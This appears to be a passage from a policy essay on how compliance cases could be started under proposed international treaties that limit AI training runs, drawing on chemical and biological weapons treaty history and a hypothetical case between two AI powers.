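Researchers in the institute's Technical Governance Team later published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a version built around the two leading AI powers. It has the same main limits on training runs and unmonitored chips. They estimate that some existing models had already exceeded the training limit, with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, taking about four times the permitted amount of training and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

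The biggest change in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is that an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the decisions. Other states with significant power or particular influence over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. A technical body would coordinate verification.

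If the council has only two members, a majority requires both to agree. The book's draft requires the council to approve inspections, so the United States could not send inspectors to a suspected site in China unless China voted for it, and vice versa. Excluding the accused state from the vote would leave the accuser as the only voter, so every request would succeed. Settling a dispute between the two would require at least one more member or a rule that lets the technical body decide.

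This problem is limited because the plan does not rely on challenge inspections alone. It also supports independent checks by both countries, including intelligence gathering. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips, so they could notice something wrong at a declared data centre without a council vote. The vote matters for undeclared sites, where the two-member council could act much more easily against a third country than against either of its own members.

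The book's draft makes the council more independent of any one government, but the United States and China would have to accept that others could outvote them. It is unclear whether either country would accept that, or would use its right to accuse the other.

### What insiders could report

Both drafts rely on whistleblowers, because satellites and power records show only part of what a treaty body would need to know. Heat and a large electricity supply may indicate that a building is a data centre, but they don't show whether its chips are being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

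*Article X* protects a wide range of people who report violations in good faith, and the most useful evidence would depend on who is reporting. A supplier could provide invoices showing how many chips went to an undeclared address. A technician could say where the chips are and when they run. An engineer might have training code and logs, from which the agency could estimate the FLOP. An official could reveal that a government had falsified its declaration.

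Insiders matter most for the limits on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better algorithms as well as large training runs, since better algorithms let developers get more capable AI from the same chips. A few researchers with a new training method may leave no trace that satellites or chip inventories would detect. The plan would use interviews as well as whistleblowers to check for such work. Interviews let inspectors ask for detail and compare accounts, but inspectors have to know whom to ask, and a whistleblower can point them to a project they had never heard of.

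Under the book's draft treaty, the agency must run secure, confidential reporting channels that people can use anonymously, and each state must set up a domestic channel that works with the agency's system. A whistleblower may also go to another government that has joined the treaty. An engineer in Belmark could therefore take the logs to Arland, which could use them to request an inspection.

As written, the treaty requires states to protect whistleblowers, their family members and close associates from dismissal, prosecution and other reprisals. Confidentiality agreements can't stop anyone from making a protected disclosure, and states must offer whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection. Retaliating or revealing a protected identity without authorisation would itself breach the treaty.

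Protecting people who report to a foreign government is the most contentious part of the scheme. Belmark would have trouble telling a whistleblower from a spy, and might treat the scheme as a licence for Arland to recruit its engineers. A rule that protected only reports to the agency would be easier to accept, but people who thought Belmark had informants inside the agency would have no other protected way to report abroad.

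Anonymous reports are also a problem because the council needs credible information, and an unsigned message may be a hoax or a rival's attempt to get inspectors into a sensitive site. The council could act much more easily on documents that the agency can check against chip sales or power use than on an anonymous account of a conversation about forbidden research.

A whistleblower has no right to an inspection, however good the evidence. The council may look at the material and decide to do nothing. The whistleblower's position is closer to the public's under Espoo than under Aarhus.

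The table sets these texts against the six routes used in environmental treaties. "Book" means the draft treaty on the book's website.

| Route | Council of Europe convention | US–China channel | Draft AI treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | No procedure; a party could mention a problem in its report | Warnings about a state's own models, with no case to follow | Book: a duty to report and halt a training run over the limit |
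| Party-to-party complaint | No procedure; negotiation or discussion at the Conference | None announced | Book: any party can request an inspection, which needs eight of 15 votes. Scher and colleagues: a council vote would need both the US and China |
| Secretariat referral | None | No secretariat announced | Book: the agency's analysis can bring a site before the council |
| Committee initiative | No compliance committee; the Conference can make recommendations | No committee announced | Book: the council can propose an inspection without a party's request |
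| Automatic trigger | None, even for a late report | None announced | Book: none for challenge inspections, which always need a vote |
| Communication from the public | Complaints to national authorities only | None announced | Both drafts: whistleblowers can supply evidence. Book: the council decides whether to act on it |

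## Which routes would rival AI powers use, and which would they avoid?

Rival AI powers would probably accuse each other often, but mostly in public and outside any treaty procedure. Within a treaty, they would most readily accept cases that open when a declaration is missing or inconsistent, because no government has to reveal a source or defend a decision to accuse. They would hesitate to file a complaint if their best evidence was secret, and would seldom report their own deliberate breaches.

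No AI treaty has a compliance committee yet, so everything in this section is inferred from the record of environmental treaties, adjusted for how AI differs, and from two weapons treaties whose members include the same rivals.

### How AI differs from ozone and climate

Only a few states can train the most advanced AI models, so each would suffer a large part of the harm if another cheated. This makes b large in the complaint formula, so party-to-party complaints are more likely than under the ozone treaty, where some 190 other states share the harm of a breach and none gains much by complaining. But neutral judges would be harder to find, because many committee members would come from countries that buy chips, models or weapons from one of the rivals. That makes the committee less likely to open a case itself.

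Cheating on an AI treaty would also gain a country more than exceeding a refrigerant limit, which gets it some cheap cooling. A country that secretly trains a stronger model might get a military or commercial lead, which it would lose by confessing. Aid can't make up for that loss, because a leading AI power doesn't need the money. Countries are therefore less likely to refer themselves for deliberate breaches, though a government might still report a company that had broken the limit without its knowledge.

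States are less likely to file a complaint when their evidence is secret, because proving a breach may expose how they learned of it. Montreal Protocol cases usually rest on figures that the accused state supplied, but evidence of a hidden data centre may come from spy satellites, intercepted messages or a recruited employee. A state with such evidence may prefer to pass on a confidential tip. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how treaties could bind AI agents, describes a similar problem for the state being monitored, a "security-transparency tradeoff" in which monitoring it closely enough to check compliance is likely to expose sensitive information.

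An AI training run can finish in a month or two, so any route that waits for a meeting or a round of consultations is poorly suited to AI. Automatic triggers are quicker, but they depend on rules that better algorithms can make obsolete. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers chemicals that nobody has made yet because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. An AI treaty could similarly ban training for certain purposes, but someone would then have to judge the purpose, so the trigger would no longer be automatic.

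Companies build most of the data centres and train most of the models. Their engineers and suppliers know things that foreign governments don't, which makes reports from insiders more likely. But formal complaints are harder to make, because only states are parties to a treaty, so an accuser has to show that a government ordered the breach, tolerated it or failed to supervise the company. Trapp raises the same problem with a citizen who uses a chemical weapon in an insurgency abroad, and notes that the convention doesn't say what this means for the citizen's own state.

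*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse to break a designated treaty, which might prevent some breaches without anyone having to make an accusation. But it deals with agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents to later work.

### Twenty-eight years without a challenge inspection

The closest existing equivalent to a complaint about a hidden training run is a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect a site in another party's territory. The voting rule favours the accuser because, according to Trapp, the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, whereas the draft AI treaty would require a majority in favour.

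By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports this, and also that no state had requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal procedure.

In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

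Syria is harder to explain. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta and under threat of Western air strikes. That September the Executive Council gave the OPCW's staff an even stronger power to inspect any site in Syria that a party identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council could not stop these inspections. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about Syria's declaration, yet Trapp found that no state had used this power either.

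Trapp suggests that states feared the political risk of using an untried procedure, and that a badly handled inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) asks why the United States, which had intelligence on Syrian sites, launched air strikes in 2018 instead of requesting an inspection. The strikes followed a gas attack in Douma that killed about 43 people.

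One plausible reason is that a request has to name a place, which reveals what the accuser knows. If inspectors then find nothing there, the accused state appears innocent. This explanation is an inference. The problem would be worse with AI, because a company can empty a room of servers much faster than an army can clean up a nerve-gas plant.

In Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up two teams with the government's consent, instead of using the formal procedures. One looked into reported attacks and the other into gaps in Syria's declaration. Member states had not negotiated terms of reference for either team, so the work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept.

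The doubts about the declaration were justified. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the OPCW better access. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reports that staff visited four undeclared sites in August 2025 that may have belonged to the programme, and that the former government had continuously tried to mislead the organisation. The consent-based procedure had identified the problem but could not resolve it while that government was in power.

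Russia and Ukraine have also accused each other of chemical attacks and asked the OPCW for assistance instead of a formal investigation. In three visits to Ukraine, OPCW experts confirmed that CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare, had been present on the battlefield. Russia requested assistance on 7 July 2025, and as of 3 October it was still exchanging letters with the OPCW about how the organisation might respond.

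The OPCW's secretariat can't solve this by acting alone, because it "cannot initiate any investigation". Unlike the parties to most environmental treaties, the OPCW's member governments kept the power to start investigations for themselves, but they have not used the formal procedures.

Missing paperwork has been easier to deal with. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations had not been submitted, and the United States had also been late in declaring its chemical industry. The OPCW wanted to avoid calling this non-compliance, so its staff visited governments to encourage them to file and, where possible, collected the papers on the spot.

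The OPCW took a similar approach in 2011, when Russia and the United States were about to miss the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. The parties agreed on progress reports and visits in a decision that used the word "compliance" only in its preamble. Rivals can evidently accept scrutiny of a failure that everyone can see, and it probably helped that both countries were late.

### Russia's complaint against the United States

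The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can call a consultative meeting of all the parties or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, as Zanders (2023) describes in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*.

Within two weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of funding military biological research there. By the end of May it had taken the accusation to the Security Council three times, apparently without consulting the United States or Ukraine. On 13 June it sent Washington a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were unreadable and promised to respond within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and called for a consultative meeting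 on 29 June.

Eighty-nine parties attended the meeting, which ran from late August to 9 September. Ukraine and the United States answered the concerns Russia had sent them, but Russia kept raising new ones. On the first day of the September session, other delegations discovered that Russia was already seeking co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia was not interested in the answers and mainly wanted to justify the war and put its opponents on the defensive.

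In October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty. Its draft resolution proposed an investigation by experts from the council's members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The experts would have had until 30 November to report.

Only Russia and China voted for the resolution on 2 November. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained by prior arrangement. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that council members voted against the proposal, but only three did. The abstentions were enough to defeat it, because a resolution needs nine votes in favour.

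Russia used the defeat to make its case again. Its delegate said the country was "extremely disappointed" and accused Western governments of behaving as if the law did not apply to them, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022).

Russia also revealed no secrets by complaining. Zanders found that many of the documents it described as classified had been on public websites for years. A government with a true accusation from a well-placed spy would have much more to lose. A complaint route may therefore attract accusers with weak evidence and deter those with strong evidence.

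The treaty's only earlier consultative meeting, in 1997, was confidential. It considered Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest from an aircraft. The chair reported that the participants could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed.

In 2022 the parties published the documents. Think Global Health, a health policy website, argues that publishing them preserves the consultation process for legitimate concerns. The argument has some merit, since Russia failed to persuade most of the parties and outsiders can read the arguments for themselves. But the parties reached no common conclusion, which would have required the accuser and the accused to agree. Russia then blocked any mention of the meeting in the final document of the treaty's review conference that December.

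### Accusing companies in public

The United States made its main recent accusation against Chinese AI developers without using a treaty. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

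No treaty committee could have heard the case, because no treaty bans distillation. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that the practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

The US government chose the timing, decided how much evidence to release and named companies without having to prove that the Chinese state was responsible. It did not need anyone else's vote. A complaint to a committee would have meant giving up some of this control.

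But a public accusation does not settle factual disputes. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An independent technical body might have been able to judge which account was more accurate.

After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain publicly accused Russia, ran a national criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to independently confirm the identity of the poison. Its official statements also alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme, but Trapp notes that it never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW. An AI power might similarly make an accusation itself and ask a technical body to confirm one narrow fact, such as how much computing power a released model probably took to train.

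### A suspected training run in Arland

Suppose two AI rivals, Arland and Belmark, belong to a treaty that limits the size of training runs, requires states to declare large data centres and offers all six routes for starting a case. The committee next meets in 30 days. If it orders an inspection, Arland has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

Belmark's satellites have spotted a new power line and rows of cooling units at an undeclared warehouse in Arland. Belmark has also intercepted messages from an engineer at an Arland company, who says that an illegal training run there began 10 days ago and has 50 days left. Belmark can show the pictures, but if it shows the messages, the company will know that Belmark can read them. The table shows how each route would probably go. All of its entries are inferences.

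| Route | Who would act | What they would risk | Where the case would stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | Arland's government | Losing the model and angering the company | Before it starts: the government either wants the run or doesn't know about it |
| Party-to-party complaint | Belmark | Its source, a failed inspection and a complaint in return | At the evidence stage: the pictures show a building that uses a lot of power, but not what its chips are doing |
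| Secretariat referral | The treaty's staff | Arland's funding and cooperation | In correspondence: Arland says the building is a warehouse for frozen food, and the staff can't disprove it |
| Committee initiative | Committee members, perhaps after a private word from Belmark | Accusations that they are working for Belmark | At the vote, if enough members depend on Arland |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody | Little, since no state has to accuse another | Before it starts: nobody expects a report from a site that isn't on the list |
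| Communication from the public | An engineer, a supplier or a neighbour | Their job, and possibly prosecution | During checks: the committee can't tell a whistleblower from a Belmark agent |

Time would also be a problem for Belmark's complaint. The Montreal timetable would be far too slow, so suppose the AI treaty gives Arland only two weeks to reply. The committee meets on day 30, argues for a week and votes on day 37. Inspectors could enter on day 38, with 12 days of training left, but a two-week delay at any stage would let the company finish training before they arrived.

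Even if the inspectors came on time, Arland would have known for more than five weeks which building Belmark was watching. In that time, the company could copy the half-trained model, continue training it elsewhere and leave behind servers that answer customers' questions. Arland would then have a clean inspection report and could accuse Belmark of harassment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping the run is worth $100 million to Belmark, its access to the secret messages is worth $60 million, and any complaint costs it $10 million in diplomatic trouble. A complaint based on the pictures alone has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected gain is $30 million less $10 million, or $20 million. Adding the messages would raise the chance to 80 per cent, but Belmark would also lose its $60 million source, so the expected gain would be $80 million less $70 million, or $10 million.

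Belmark is therefore better off filing the weaker complaint. The committee would receive thin evidence from a hostile government and couldn't know whether Belmark was withholding evidence or had no more. An honest complaint could look much like Russia's in 2022.

Instead of filing a complaint, Belmark might give the pictures to a newspaper, ask its allies to stop selling chips to the company or try to sabotage the run. It could also ask Arland privately about the warehouse, through a channel like the one the United States and China are planning, but this would warn Arland just as a complaint would.

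### Why rivals might complain often

There are good reasons to expect many more complaints than this. Each rival would gain directly from exposing the other. A successful complaint could stop a competitor's best model and turn undecided countries against the competitor, and even a failed one could take up its engineers' time. Intelligence services would be watching anyway, so collecting the evidence would take little extra work. Rivalry also hasn't stopped governments from using formal procedures. The United States, the EU, China and Russia have made about 130 complaints against one another at the WTO.

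The WTO record is the best evidence for this view, but tariffs are published, so a government can challenge one without revealing a source. The chemical weapons treaty is a closer match for hidden training runs, because both the suspected activity and the evidence are often secret. Although some of its parties had strong reasons to expose each other, none had requested a challenge inspection in 28 years.

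The number of complaints under an AI treaty would probably depend on how much of the evidence was public. Rivals might complain often about late declarations, or about a released model that must have taken more computing power than the treaty allows. They would complain much less about hidden sites, though such complaints could become common too if monitoring of chips and electricity became good enough for governments to rely on shared data.

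Frequent complaints would not necessarily be a good sign, because a government might request an inspection mainly to learn about a competitor's hardware and methods, or to respond to a complaint against itself. The draft AI treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would limit the disruption, but if the council approved too many weak requests, there might be no inspections left for a serious one.

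### What could a treaty do about it?

Treaty designers could make the useful routes easier to use and limit abuse of the others. None of the following options has been tried in an AI treaty, so the assessments are inferences.

Automatic triggers look most promising if the treaty ties them to declarations that someone else can check. Suppose manufacturers report selling 10,000 advanced chips to buyers in Arland, while Arland's declared data centres account for only 9,200. The missing 800 would open a case even if Belmark said nothing. This could expose the warehouse in the invented case if the company had bought its chips openly.

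The trigger would miss smuggled chips and catch honest mistakes, as Zambia's double counting under the Montreal Protocol showed. States may also object that the declarations reveal how much computing power they have. The early OPCW experience suggests that a state that misses a declaration should first be asked about it, since a harsher rule would have put almost a third of the expected declarations into formal proceedings at once.

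Companies can tolerate routine checks on what they declare. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2025 and had completed 154, in 37 countries, by early October. Similar visits to declared data centres would give inspectors practice before a rival asked them to inspect a more sensitive site.

A technical secretariat could follow up mismatches by sending the same letter to every state whose figures don't add up. But rival powers may refuse to give it this authority, given that the OPCW's secretariat can't start an investigation. They could also weaken it by withholding money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The organisation said it might have to pause its work on destroying banned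 munitions in Syria.

The missing payments show the danger even if they were not a response to any particular case. If Arland and Belmark each paid 40 per cent of an AI agency's budget, either could cripple it by withholding its share. Paying into a reserve several years ahead would help, but only until the reserve ran out.

A complaint from a third state would raise less suspicion that it was meant to hold back a competitor. Corland, which trains no large models, might complain about Arland out of concern for its own safety. But if Corland buys its computing power from Arland, it may prefer to stay quiet, and if it relies on Belmark's intelligence, Arland will call it Belmark's proxy. The Security Council vote of 2022 is not encouraging, because all ten elected members abstained, partly to avoid showing divisions, even though some were critics of Russia's allegations. Several states complaining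 together would be harder to punish than one, so the rules should explicitly allow joint complaints.

Belmark could use a confidential tip to show the secret messages to a few of the agency's staff, who would then look for evidence they could use openly, such as invoices, electricity records or commercial satellite images. If this gave a 50 per cent chance of stopping the run and a 25 per cent chance of exposing Belmark's source, Belmark would expect to gain $50 million from the chance of stopping the run and lose $15 million from the risk to its source. The net gain of $35 million is more than it could expect from either version of the complaint.

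Belmark would have to trust the staff, some of whom might come from Arland. Arland could also fairly object that it can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, or that Belmark made up the messages. Zanders similarly points out that nobody could guarantee that the papers Russia said it had captured in Ukrainian laboratories had not been tampered with. A sensible rule would let a confidential tip start an inquiry but never support a finding of breach. The same rule could cover engineers and other insiders, whose safety might depend on keeping their evidence secret.

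A screening panel could reject weak complaints quickly. It might have five technical experts, none from the accuser, the accused or their close allies, and one week to decide. Such a panel could have told the Security Council in days that many of Russia's "classified" documents were public. A rejection wouldn't stop the accuser from going to the press, but it would give other governments an independent finding to cite. The main danger is that the panel would also reject true complaints whose best evidence was secret, so it should be able to review confidential tips.

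If a complaint passed the panel, the inspection could go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This would make it harder for the accused state's allies to protect it. But the OPCW's record shows that this voting rule isn't enough to make states request inspections. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington group, has urged the convention's members to set a precedent by using the procedure. An AI treaty would do better to hold its first short-notice inspections early, over minor discrepancies, so that the first request doesn't become a diplomatic event over a serious accusation.

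Inspectors also need practical arrangements in place. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had not told the OPCW where its inspection teams could enter the country, and 107 had no recorded radio frequencies for the teams to use. A 24-hour deadline would not help much if inspectors spent the first day waiting for a visa. An AI treaty could require states to provide such details when they join, with a case opened automatically if they were missing.

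Rewards for self-reporting would have to differ from the aid that environmental treaties offer. A government that promptly reported an illegal run by one of its companies might avoid a public finding and keep its access to foreign chips. Such rewards would be useful when the government hadn't known about the run, because it could blame the company and lose little by coming forward.

Lenient treatment for states that report their own breaches could backfire when the breach is deliberate. Arland might let the company finish the training run, report it the next day and keep both the model and the lenient treatment. The treaty would therefore have to limit leniency to runs that a state reports before they finish, and require the state to stop the training and give up the half-trained model. Inspectors could watch the company delete one copy, but they would have trouble proving that it was the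 only one.
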